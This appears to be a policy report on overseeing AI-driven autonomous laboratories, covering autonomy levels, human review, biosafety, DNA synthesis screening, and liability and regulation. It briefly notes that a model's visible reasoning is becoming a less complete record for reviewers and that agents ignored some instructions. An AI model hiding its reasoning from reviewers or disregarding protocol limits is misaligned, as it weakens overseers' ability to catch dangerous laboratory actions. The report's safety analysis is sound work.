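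Alarms can overload people in a similar way. Suppose software catches 99% of dangerous steps and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, and one step in 10,000 is dangerous. Over 10,000 steps, the person receives about 100 false alarms and one real one. After dozens of false alarms, they might naturally dismiss the next one too quickly. *Safe-SDL* warns that too much information makes operators less vigilant, and recommends hiding routine status messages and highlighting anomalies and decisions. That seems right, though the paper supports it with general reasoning, not measurements from laboratories.

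The reviewer should see the exact commands, the calculated amounts and the current sensor readings, with any changes since the last approved plan marked clearly. Reading only the agent's explanation would save time, but the explanation could be incomplete. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), found signs that a model's visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record for reviewers.

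### Safe-SDL's six levels of autonomy

*Safe-SDL* proposes that laboratories reduce human involvement in stages:

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual | Gives advice | Control the experiment |
| 1. Assisted | Carries out approved steps | Approve each step |
| 2. Human-on-the-loop | Runs the experiment | Watch continuously |
| 3. Bounded autonomy | Runs alone within strict operating limits | Stay on standby |
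| 4. Supervised autonomy | Runs alone for long periods | Check periodically |
| 5. Full autonomy | Runs independently | Have no required role |

*Safe-SDL* treats Level 5 as theoretical because of the limits of current AI systems and regulations. The level names can be confusing because "supervised autonomy" involves less supervision than "bounded autonomy". A-Lab's night shift looks closest to Level 3.

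Setting a level for each step is more useful than setting one for the whole laboratory, because the danger can change from one step to the next. The same robot could measure plates at Level 4 and ask for approval at Level 1 before adding a reactive ingredient.

Under *Safe-SDL*, an incident or a broken limit automatically moves the system down a level, and it can't move up again until people have found the cause and confirmed the correction. This is a good rule, but it needs staff to carry it out. If a system drops from Level 3 to Level 2 overnight and nobody is there to watch, the laboratory should stop the work safely.

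### Are 300 successful runs enough?

Under *Safe-SDL*'s rule of hundreds of successful operations, a system could move from Level 2 to Level 3 after 300 runs without an incident. Even if the runs were similar and independent, the 95% upper bound on its incident rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/300), would be about 1% per run. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 runs are too few to establish that. A laboratory with a true rate of 0.5% per run would have a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without an incident.

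The test becomes even weaker if the laboratory restarts the count after every incident. A laboratory with a true incident rate of 1% would need about 1,900 runs on average to get 300 clean ones in a row, and would have about 19 incidents along the way. Restarting may be fair if staff have fixed the cause, but anyone deciding whether to allow more autonomy should see the whole record.

New experiments weaken the inference further because the calculation assumes that future runs will resemble past ones. If 290 of the 300 runs used food colouring and ten used a hot, reactive mixture, only those ten are relevant to judging the hot mixture. With no incidents in ten runs, the upper bound on its incident rate is about 26%. An agent that searches for better results will keep moving into conditions it hasn't tried.

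The runs may not be independent either. If all 300 used the same bottle of an ingredient, they provide little evidence about what will happen with the next bottle. Changing the model, the robot or the operating limits also makes the old record less relevant.

Promotion from Level 2 changes the system because it removes the person watching. Suppose operators stepped in during six of the 300 runs and prevented an accident each time. The laboratory would record no incidents, but without the operators the rate might have been 2%. A laboratory should count every intervention as evidence about how the system would behave alone.

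A laboratory therefore needs other evidence, such as deliberate fault tests and physical limits on how much energy the experiment can release, before removing human oversight from work where one failure could injure someone.

### Choosing the goal or checking each step

Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded the laboratory AI company LabOS, argues that people should direct the research and let machines do most of the work. In an interview with GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, he said scientists should set objectives and constraints, govern risks and interpret results, while AI handles the execution. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) proposes a similar division, with people also making the high-consequence decisions.

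There is a good case for letting scientists decide which results are worth pursuing, since they are better placed than an agent to judge, and for letting machines repeat tested procedures, since they don't get bored. Cong cites self-driving cars, which have a crash rate per mile 68% lower than human drivers in the same environment. But that figure is about driving, so it isn't evidence that an agent would be safer than a chemist at handling a new reaction.

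Laboratory execution also isn't always routine, so approving a goal doesn't settle what the agent will do. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a 2026 review, finds that systems in which a language model interprets instructions as it goes still need frequent human intervention, despite claims of autonomy. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, the journal version of Mandal and colleagues' study, reports that agents were sensitive to small changes in the wording of instructions.

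Cong recommends telling the agent that any action outside the protocol needs human approval. This is a useful default, but an agent might ignore it, as Mandal and colleagues' agents ignored some of their instructions. The equipment should therefore enforce the rule as well.

Reviewing every risky step gives people a chance to stop an action that looked harmless in the original plan. This works well when there are few such steps and reviewers have time to think about each one. When there are many, it slows the work and may also be less effective.

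Suppose a campaign has 1,000 steps, ten of them dangerous. A tired person who reviews them all might catch 60% of the dangerous ones, or six. If software selects 50 steps for review, a less tired person might catch 90% of the dangerous steps among them. That would be about eight if the 50 include nine dangerous steps, but only about five if they include six, which is worse than reviewing everything.

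With these numbers, selective review is better only if the software finds more than two thirds of the dangerous steps. A laboratory that hasn't measured this share has little basis for using the software to select which steps people see. A person should review any step that could injure someone and can't be undone, even if the software hasn't flagged it.

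## What changes when the work involves dangerous organisms, toxins or chemicals?

A reviewer has to recognise a step as harmful to stop it, which is harder when the hazard is an infection or a poison. An overheating flask can set off an alarm within minutes, but a worker who breathes in an infectious organism may feel well for days and pass it on to people outside the laboratory. A customer may also intend to cause harm, in which case the danger comes from an experiment that works as planned.

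Specialists distinguish biosafety, which is protection against accidental exposure or release, from biosecurity, which is protection against theft or deliberate misuse. World Health Organization guidance covers biosecurity incidents including physical break-ins, problems with staff, cyberattacks and deliberate events.

### Accidents, surprises and misuse

| What goes wrong | Example | What helps most | Why other safeguards may not help |
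|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental exposure | A robot drops a plate and a worker breathes in the droplets | Enclosures, filtered air, protective clothing | The customer is honest, so identity checks find nothing |
| Unexpectedly hazardous product | A search for a stronger drug produces a compound more toxic than anyone predicted | Tiny quantities, and treating unknown products as dangerous | No list of restricted substances includes a compound that nobody has made before |
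| Misuse by a customer | Someone gives a false reason for an experiment | Checks on identity, purpose and materials | Good containment protects the staff, not the customer's intended victims |
| Misuse by an intruder | Someone takes over an honest customer's account | Secure logins, and limits built into the equipment | The account belongs to a customer who has already passed the checks |

Guarding against intruders falls partly to computer security staff, who may not work closely with the biosafety officer. In September 2026, members of both houses of the US Congress proposed a bill that would direct CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to strengthen protections for biotechnology. *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* (Starks, 2026) reports that the biotechnology industry has no critical-infrastructure designation of its own.

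### Biosafety levels

Laboratories that handle organisms usually work at one of four biosafety levels. The details vary between countries, but the American version is typical:

| Level | Organisms | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Open benches, handwashing, basic protective clothing |
| 2 | Can cause disease, with a moderate hazard | Restricted access, and a biosafety cabinet for work that may create splashes or airborne droplets |
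| 3 | Can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled | Cabinets for all open work, inward airflow, two sets of self-closing doors |
| 4 | High risk of life-threatening disease, often with no vaccine or treatment | Sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits, in an isolated part of the building |

Containment has two layers. Primary containment, such as a biosafety cabinet that filters its air, keeps the organism away from the worker. Secondary containment, such as the room's doors and airflow, keeps it away from everyone else. The right level of containment depends on the procedure as well as the organism, because shaking or spraying a liquid can put droplets into the air.

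Robots keep people's hands away from samples, but enclosing a robot doesn't necessarily contain the hazardous material it handles. NPR's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026) reports that each robot at Ginkgo's Boston laboratory works in a glass case. A glass case can stop a moving arm from hitting someone but may not filter the air. When a plate jams, someone has to open the case and may find a spill that the robot has already spread.

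An agent can change a procedure in seconds, but it can't add the airflow or second set of doors that the new procedure may need. The software in a Biosafety Level 1 laboratory should therefore offer the agent only organisms and procedures suitable for that level. Biosafety levels don't cover chemical toxicity, so a room suitable for a harmless bacterium may be unsuitable for a toxin that the bacterium could make.

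### Review by committee

In the United States, institutions that receive federal health research funding for work with engineered genetic material need an institutional biosafety committee. It has at least five members, two of whom have no other connection with the institution. Researchers describe the organism, the genetic change, the procedures and the planned containment to the committee, which assesses the risk, sets the containment level and can require changes. Researchers must report any significant changes they later make to the work.

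This arrangement relies on the experiment staying much the same between meetings. If a committee meets monthly and an agent finishes one round a day, the agent can revise the experiment about 30 times before the members see it again. Even if each revision is small, the thirtieth experiment could be very different from the one they approved.

Reviewing every round would be impractical, so the committee could approve a range instead: named organisms, listed genetic changes, maximum volumes and permitted procedures. The agent could revise freely inside that range, and the software would block anything outside it. GPT-5 worked within a range of this kind in the protein study. Changing the amount of an ordinary salt within the permitted range would need no new review. Other changes should trigger one because they undermine something the reviewers relied on:

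| Change | Why the old approval may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| A new organism, cell line or genetic change | The committee set the containment level for a different hazard |
| A procedure that makes more droplets or dust | More material could reach someone's lungs |
| A larger volume or higher concentration | A spill would expose people to more |
| A new goal or reward formula | The agent may search in a direction that nobody assessed |
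| An unexpected sign of toxicity or infectivity | The original estimate of the hazard was probably wrong |
| A new customer, or a new destination for samples | Earlier checks covered someone else |

Changes to the reward formula deserve particular attention because they may look like administrative edits. If a team stops rewarding protein yield and starts rewarding a biological effect on human cells, the robots might make the same movements with the same equipment while the search moves towards much riskier products.

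An unexpected sign of danger should stop the experiment as well as trigger a review. Otherwise, the laboratory could make more of the hazardous product in its next round before the review committee meets.

### Keeping track of chemicals

Biosafety committees don't usually review ordinary chemistry. Much of the oversight of chemicals depends on the inventory, which records each container's contents, amount, concentration and location, and who may use it. Staff can use these records to keep incompatible substances apart, cap the total amount in a room, and lock away restricted materials.

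An automated laboratory can compare its inventory with the robots' logs. If a bottle held 500 millilitres and the logs show that robots used 120, then 380 should remain. If the bottle contains only 350, someone needs to account for the missing 30. The comparison alone can't show whether a pump delivered too much, the liquid evaporated or a person took it.

A laboratory's inventory should list expected products and waste as well as purchases, because two unrestricted chemicals can react to form something more dangerous than either. When an agent revises a recipe, the software should repeat the safety check on everything the new recipe could reasonably produce. The software can't do this reliably for unfamiliar chemistry, which is a good reason to keep the first batches very small.

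Deliberate chemical misuse is difficult to prevent with lists alone, because many dangerous chemicals have legitimate uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons, covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it. A laboratory therefore has to consider the customer's purpose as well as the chemical's identity. Inspectors and suppliers still need lists to know which chemicals to check.

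### What cloud laboratories check

Cloud laboratories have to make these judgements about people they may never meet. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes the usual process. A customer creates a profile with personal details, a company or university affiliation, and payment information, then plans the experiment in the provider's software. The customer may send samples or use the provider's materials. Many providers share results almost immediately and let the customer adjust the experiment while it runs.

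Six kinds of safeguard could apply along the way:

| Safeguard | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Who is asking, and whether the organisation exists | Whether the customer's plans are harmless |
| Review of the stated purpose | Whether the experiment makes sense for that purpose | Whether the purpose is true |
| Restricted materials | Whether the customer may use a listed substance | Whether an unlisted substance is safe |
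| Synthesis screening | Whether ordered DNA or RNA resembles a known hazard | Hazards that don't depend on ordered genetic material |
| Logs | What the customer requested and the robots did | What happens to the results or samples afterwards |
| Referral to experts | Whether an unusual request has a good explanation | Problems that nobody refers to the experts |

Customer checks come at the start, and logs are most useful after something has gone wrong. An agent that revises the experiment every few hours could stop serving the original purpose even if the customer stays the same. Reviewers should therefore keep checking the purpose during the campaign by comparing the latest experiments with the request that the provider first accepted.

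Export controls have a similar timing problem. The Australia Group, an informal body of 43 participants including the EU and its member states, agrees on lists of pathogens, toxins, chemical ingredients and equipment that its participants control. Brockmann and colleagues explain that sending a listed item to a cloud laboratory in another country, or sending samples back, may require a licence. Some technical data and software are also controlled, so a controlled transfer could occur at almost any stage. Unlisted items may need a licence too if someone suspects a link to a weapons programme. Most cloud-laboratory results would probably be exempt as basic research, but each case must be assessed separately. If an agent returns new results every night, an assessment made when the customer signed up may soon be out of date.

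Cloud laboratories told The Guardian in 2022 that they review every experiment customers schedule and can reject work that seems illegal or dangerous. They added that their detailed records make these experiments easier to monitor than work in a traditional laboratory. That is plausible, and VERID, the Google software that Delley and colleagues used, already keeps such records. But records can help prevent harm only if someone examines them in time, and the companies' statements don't show how often their reviewers catch a harmful request. Brockmann and colleagues warn that limited screening might not deter a determined customer who can hide their identity and intentions.

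Ginkgo's founders told NPR that people still need to supply the right questions and constraints for experiments, but NPR's account doesn't describe how Ginkgo checks its customers.

Model developers add another set of controls. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced stronger safeguards on some of their most capable models because of concerns about biological weapons. These safeguards include programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. The programs can check only what passes through the developer's service, so they can't confirm who is running a laboratory or what is in its bottles. A request to move liquid between two wells looks the same whether the liquid is food colouring or a toxin.

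*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that content filters are poorly suited to biological AI tools because nobody can yet predict biological function reliably. It proposes three tiers of customer checks, modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. These checks seem a useful addition, but dropping the content filters would be a mistake, because a trustworthy scientist can still make a dangerous error and an intruder can use a trustworthy scientist's account.

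### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA have the most developed checks. In synthesis screening, software compares the ordered sequence with sequences linked to dangerous organisms or toxins, and the company checks the customer. An expert can then review a flagged order and ask what it is for. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* traces the voluntary system to 2009, when leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agreed to screen sequences and customers, keep records, and follow guidelines for referring worrying orders to the authorities.

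Order screening by DNA manufacturers is especially useful when an agent orders DNA without a person reviewing each sequence, as in Google's aptamer study. The manufacturer can catch a hazard that the laboratory's staff and software have missed, and the agent has no control over the manufacturer's decision.

Until recently, American policy relied heavily on suppliers vouching for themselves. In its short *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, for example, Molecular Assemblies "self-attests" to complying with the government's 2024 rules. The statement may well be true, but it gives a buyer no independent evidence.

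On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced those rules. President Trump had ordered a revision within 90 days in May 2025, so the new policy was 15 months late. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards for screening and test the screeners. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the health department will publish a list of suppliers that meet the requirements. Once the rules take effect, anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from suppliers on that list.

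NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, sets out what suppliers have to do:

- Send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, to a verified screener.
- Verify the customer's identity.
- Report flagged orders to the authorities.
- Keep records for at least eight years.

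The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. Each machine must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. In effect, this restricts what both the agent and its user can make.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution. But the policy won't be fully in force until October 2027, and NIST's work depends on available funding, so there are no results yet.

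Privately funded laboratories fall outside these duties. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States receives no federal money. Many suppliers may screen every customer, but the policy doesn't require it. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the requirements, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law that covers every supplier. In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

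Major American gene synthesis companies have endorsed screening legislation for the whole market, so industry opposition doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to mandatory screening. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that mandatory rules would help responsible firms compete against those that don't screen.

British guidance, published in October 2024, applies to users and providers across the country, whoever funds them. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that providers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask customers to update their information every 18 months. For some sequences, customers also have to prove that they can legally have the material. In August 2026, Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* reported that Britain was planning tighter controls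 on the use of AI in gene-making technology.

The European Union has no fully harmonised screening requirement, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026), though ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, notes that the European Commission has included screening in proposed biotechnology legislation. No binding global standard exists either. The international technical standard ISO 20688-2:2024 sets requirements for screening, but countries don't have to adopt it, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2026). American rules might still spread, since Mehta and Hopkins (2026) suggest in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may start screening to keep their access to the American market.

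The public will find it hard to judge whether any of this works. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also wants public information to be too vague for a criminal to tell which providers might let an order through. That is sensible, but it means outsiders can't simply compare companies' test results. Confidential testing by NIST would be a reasonable compromise if the agency publishes overall results without naming the companies that failed.

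### Does automation make misuse easier?

Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told NPR that AI could let people with little or no scientific training run experiments with questionable aims. He thinks biology has been protected until now partly because it is hard to master. A cloud laboratory removes some of that difficulty by supplying the equipment and doing the pipetting, and an agent may do some of the planning.

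There is some evidence that agents can lower the skill required. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents and found that they could begin to use specialised biological software, which could make such tools accessible to less expert users. But the study concerned choosing and operating software, so it didn't show that a novice with an agent could complete a dangerous project in a laboratory. The researchers recommend targeted tests of what agents can design.

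Brockmann and colleagues describe several remaining obstacles to misuse. A person needs materials, equipment and money, as well as tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. In 2025, customers still needed laboratory experience to set up an experiment properly and anticipate how it might fail. Cloud laboratories couldn't perform every technique or fully replace watching an experiment in person. Brockmann and colleagues expect any contribution from these laboratories to a weapons programme to come mainly in development and testing, because large-scale production would very likely attract attention. They think a state with a small research team could gain considerably from a cloud laboratory, so the risk isn't limited to untrained individuals.

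Some of these barriers are getting lower. In Google's dye experiments, an agent diagnosed a pipetting fault that might once have needed an experienced technician, though a person had to diagnose another fault. Tacit knowledge may not be a permanent barrier, but an agent's success with food colouring does not show that it can handle a dangerous organism.

The number of cloud laboratories also matters, because a small number of providers would limit the immediate risk and make it easier for governments to work with all of them. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes inflated counts and warns biosecurity advocates against "crying wolf where there's only a pup". The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cloud laboratory. The 2024 American framework used the term only for highly automated laboratories with diverse equipment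 that people can operate remotely through software, which excludes many laboratories that just own robots.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026), DNA synthesis controls and export controls are the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful biological agents from scratch, but governments lack the information and enforcement capacity to keep up as technical barriers fall.

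The evidence so far gives more reason to worry that automation helps with specific steps, such as planning and testing, than that it lets a novice do everything. Who owns the robots may matter as much as how capable they are. A customer who can't do the work alone has to send the request to a cloud laboratory, whose staff can question, refuse or report it. Someone who buys similar robots and runs them privately needs more money and skill, but no provider sees the experiment. Checks on materials then matter more, because the owner still has to get the DNA, organisms and chemicals from somewhere.

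## Which laws and standards apply, and who answers for an accident?

A company that runs laboratory robots has to protect the people who work beside them, whether it uses the robots for its own research or rents them out. That duty applies whether a scientist or an AI agent chose the experiment, so the law is much clearer about the employer's responsibility for an accident than about that of the customer whose agent designed the experiment or the company that trained the model.

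### One accident, five roles

Suppose a small drug company asks an agent that runs on another company's language model to improve a reaction. The agent submits an experiment to an American cloud laboratory, whose software accepts it. The mixture overheats and a seal fails. A technician opens the enclosure, breathes in the vapour, and is admitted to hospital overnight.

| Role | Main duty | What is unclear |
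|---|---|---|
| Customer | Describe the samples and their hazards accurately, and take reasonable care | Whether it answers for a dangerous recipe that its agent wrote and nobody read |
| Model developer | Take reasonable care, and warn users about known weaknesses | Whether a bad plan makes the model a defective product |
| Equipment maker | Sell equipment that is safe in its intended and foreseeable uses | Whether a strange sequence of commands from an agent is a foreseeable use |
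| Cloud laboratory | Control the site and the hazards on it | How thoroughly it has to check a customer's experiment |
| Employer | Protect and train the technician, and report the injury | Very little |

The cloud laboratory is usually also the employer. If a staffing agency employs the technician, both companies can have duties towards her.

In the United States, workers' compensation generally pays for an injury at work no matter who was at fault. In return, the worker usually can't sue the employer for negligence. She can still sue the other companies involved, and the cause of the accident largely determines which one. The obvious target is the customer if it sent a solution stronger than its label said, or the equipment maker if a pressure switch was faulty.

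Responsibility is hardest to assign when every label was right, every machine worked, and the agent chose a bad dose within the permitted range. The customer set the goal, the laboratory set the range, and the developer knew its model sometimes makes mistakes. The agent can't pay damages, because the law doesn't treat software as a person. A court would have to decide which of the companies had been careless, and no reported decision seems to deal with an injury from an experiment that an agent chose.

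The nearest cases are about chatbots, not equipment. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims against the company Character.AI go ahead over a teenager's conversations with its chatbot. Europe has gone further by passing new product-liability rules that expressly count software as a product, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The rules make it easier to bring a claim against a software company, but the technician would still have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

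### Four kinds of rule

People often call all of these rules "requirements", but they bind different people:

| Kind of rule | Who has to follow it | Example | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Everyone it covers | Workplace chemical limits | Fines, orders to stop, sometimes prosecution |
| Voluntary standard | Anyone who adopts it, or whose contract or national law requires it | ISO 10218, on industrial robots | Nothing automatic, but a court may see it as evidence of carelessness |
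| Contract | The companies that signed it | A cloud laboratory's terms of service | Damages, or a closed account |
| Funder condition | Whoever takes the money | Review by a biosafety committee | Loss of funding |

A contract can settle which company pays another after an accident, but it can't cancel the employer's legal duties or the claims of a technician who didn't sign it.

### American rules for laboratories

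*Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories*, a standard from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, requires employers to keep exposures below legal limits, train staff and write a chemical hygiene plan, which sets out the procedures and equipment that protect staff. The plan must also identify which operations need the employer's approval before they start. This approval requirement has legal force, though the employer decides which operations it covers.

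OSHA's laboratory rule, *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018), covers work at "laboratory scale", in containers that one person can handle easily and safely, and excludes production. For the work it covers, the rule largely replaces OSHA's ordinary health standards. A self-driving laboratory that finds a good compound and starts making commercial quantities therefore has to follow the ordinary standards, even if its robots stay the same.

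It also deals with chemicals that harm health, so it doesn't cover a robot arm that hits someone. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general rules, including the duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. If a machine could start unexpectedly, another rule generally requires staff to cut off its power before servicing it. This is especially important when an agent can restart a robot from another building.

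OSHA's advice on unattended work is in an appendix, OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Hazardous Chemicals in Laboratories (Non-Mandatory Appendix); Technical Amendment* (2013). It recommends four things:

- Leave the lights on.
- Put up signs that describe the experiment and its hazardous substances.
- Have other workers look in from time to time, if possible.
- Post the name of someone to contact in an emergency.

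Some hazards may also need special precautions and alarms. This advice suits a chemist who leaves a flask stirring overnight, but a paper sign soon goes out of date if an agent changes the recipe every few hours. A screen by the door showing each vessel's current contents would work better.

The appendix also tells people never to run unauthorised experiments and to avoid working alone, which may be hard in a cloud laboratory with one technician on the night shift. But the appendix isn't compulsory, as its title indicates, and American workplace law doesn't forbid unattended experiments. An inspector could still penalise an employer that left a known serious hazard unattended despite having a practical way to reduce the danger.

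The laboratory rule protects employees, so it doesn't cover a student who isn't on the payroll or a customer who visits to watch a run.

### Europe's rules for machines that learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks and design it to be safe.

A laboratory can become a manufacturer without selling anything, because the definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who builds machinery for their own use. The definition of machinery includes several machines arranged to work as a whole, so a laboratory that links a robot arm, a pipetting robot and a plate reader may have to assess the combined system, even if each maker has already assessed its own device.

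The Regulation exempts machinery specially designed and built for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A rig that a university group builds for one project might qualify. A permanent cloud laboratory full of commercial robots probably wouldn't, but the Regulation doesn't define "temporary".

The strictest treatment applies to "self-evolving" systems that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, meaning a function that protects people and whose failure could increase the risk to them. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside body has to assess these systems. What matters is the job the software does:

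| Software | Does it ensure a safety function? | Outside assessment as a self-evolving system? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that chooses recipes | Probably not | Probably not |
| A fixed program that turns off a heater at 80 °C | Yes | No, because it doesn't learn |
| A camera system that stops a robot arm when someone comes near, and keeps learning | Yes | Yes |
| The same camera system, with its model frozen before sale | Yes | Unclear |

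The last row matters because most models stop learning before anyone uses them. Cristal Standards (2025), a commercial site, argues that the Regulation's test depends on what a system can do as well as when it learns. If so, some frozen models could count, but this is one company's interpretation, not a ruling.

The first row matters more for self-driving laboratories. The agent that decides what to mix may not need outside assessment, even though a much simpler camera system does. That is defensible if fixed interlocks protect people from the agent's mistakes, but it is a poor arrangement if the laboratory relies on the agent to avoid dangerous mixtures. In that case, a regulator might decide that the agent does ensure a safety function.

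The Regulation also restricts what a learning machine may change. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, an agent that finds a better yield at 85 °C can't raise a safety limit of 80 °C. A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Its software-based safety systems must keep records of their safety decisions for a year.

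One requirement that directly affects human oversight is that designers must reduce strain on operators, including by "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A laboratory that makes someone watch a screen all night in case the agent makes a mistake relies on the kind of monitoring its designers should have tried to avoid.

These rules suit moving machinery better than new chemistry. Materials that a machine uses or creates must not endanger people, but this requirement covers only the conditions the manufacturer foresaw and foreseeable abnormal situations. A pipetting robot stays within its task and movement space no matter which two liquids it mixes, and its manufacturer can hardly foresee a compound nobody has made before.

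### The AI Act and its research exemption

The detailed rules for high-risk AI in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, were originally due to apply to AI in machinery too. In July 2026, the European Union moved those requirements into the Machinery Regulation to avoid overlap. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German body for workplace safety and standards, reports that the change was contentious for a long time and came at short notice. The European Commission must write the requirements as additions to the Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. For about 18 months from January 2027, laboratories may therefore have the Regulation's own rules on learning systems without these additions. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that how much protection the additions give will depend on what the Commission writes.

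The AI Act also exempts AI systems and models that people build and use only for scientific research and development (*Article 2*, amended text, artificialintelligenceact.eu). An optimiser that a university writes for its own chemistry robots would probably qualify. GPT-5 wouldn't, because OpenAI sells it for many purposes. Other AI systems remain subject to the Act when people use them for research, according to one of the Act's explanatory recitals on the same site.

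Many laboratory agents fall between those examples. A cloud laboratory might use a general-purpose model to build an agent that only plans experiments. The agent could be exempt even though the model isn't, but no court has decided this. Researchers and companies seem to find the exemption unclear, since Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act* notes that stakeholders have asked for more detail on how to use it.

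A separate exemption covers research and testing before an AI system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. This definition fits poorly with an agent whose real workplace is a laboratory, where its mistakes could injure the staff.

The exemption may matter less than it appears, because an agent that doesn't qualify isn't automatically high-risk. The strict rules cover AI used as a safety component in certain products and AI used for listed purposes such as recruitment and policing. Choosing chemical recipes isn't a listed purpose. The employer also has the same duties under workplace law whether or not the agent is exempt.

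### What the technical standards can express

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international standard for industrial robots. One part covers companies that make robots, and the other covers companies that build them into working systems. The standard requires a risk assessment and reliable ways to stop the robot, and it limits how hard a robot may press on a person who shares its space. Makers of pipetting robots more often follow the IEC 61010 family of standards for laboratory equipment, which covers dangers such as electric shock, heat, pressure and escaping gas. Neither standard lists chemicals that an agent must not mix.

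Communication standards could carry some of that information. According to elmerdata.ai, SiLA 2 lets instruments provide software-readable descriptions of what they can do, and OPC UA LADS adds details such as whether a device is calibrated. The designers of a rival system argue that SiLA 2 can't express physical safety limits or hazard classes for each function. They have an interest in finding faults, and their criticism seems too broad, because a SiLA 2 description can include minimum and maximum values for a setting. But a maximum of 100 °C applies to the heater, whatever is being heated, and that temperature could be harmless for water but dangerous for another substance.

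Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard includes each device's limits, but it is still a preview and has the same weakness. None of these standards is compulsory in itself. In Europe, though, following an officially recognised standard can create a legal presumption that a machine meets the requirements the standard covers, so manufacturers have a strong reason to use one.

### Contracts and public money

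Contracts have to settle questions that laws and standards leave open. elmerdata.ai describes an agent at Carnegie Mellon that judged a dilution experiment too poor to accept. It discarded the plate, lowered the highest concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre, and reran the experiment without asking anyone. The team had designed it to do this, and the plate held only dye. At a cloud laboratory, the same decision could use up a customer's only sample or change the experiment beyond what the staff had reviewed. The contract should therefore state what the agent may change, how much material it may use, and who can stop it.

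Public funders already attach safety conditions to some of this work. The US Department of Energy requires contractors at its sites, which include Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, to have an approved programme for protecting workers. Federal funding for health research comes with biosafety review, and life-sciences grants will come with rules on buying DNA. These conditions would apply to a self-driving laboratory doing the relevant work, but they aren't designed to set how closely a person should supervise an agent.

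### Which accidents have to be reported?

American employers have to tell OSHA about a work-related death within eight hours, according to eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*. They have 24 hours to report an amputation, the loss of an eye or an admission to hospital. The cloud laboratory would therefore have to report the technician's injury, but not if the hospital had treated her and sent her home.

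An employer's duty to report to OSHA also depends on timing. According to OSHA's *Reporting Fatalities and Severe Injuries/Illnesses*, a hospital admission counts only if it happens within 24 hours of the incident, and a death only if it happens within 30 days. If a technician breathes in an infectious organism on Monday and is admitted to hospital on Thursday, the employer doesn't have to report it to OSHA. This is a serious gap for biology laboratories, although other rules may require a report for particular organisms.

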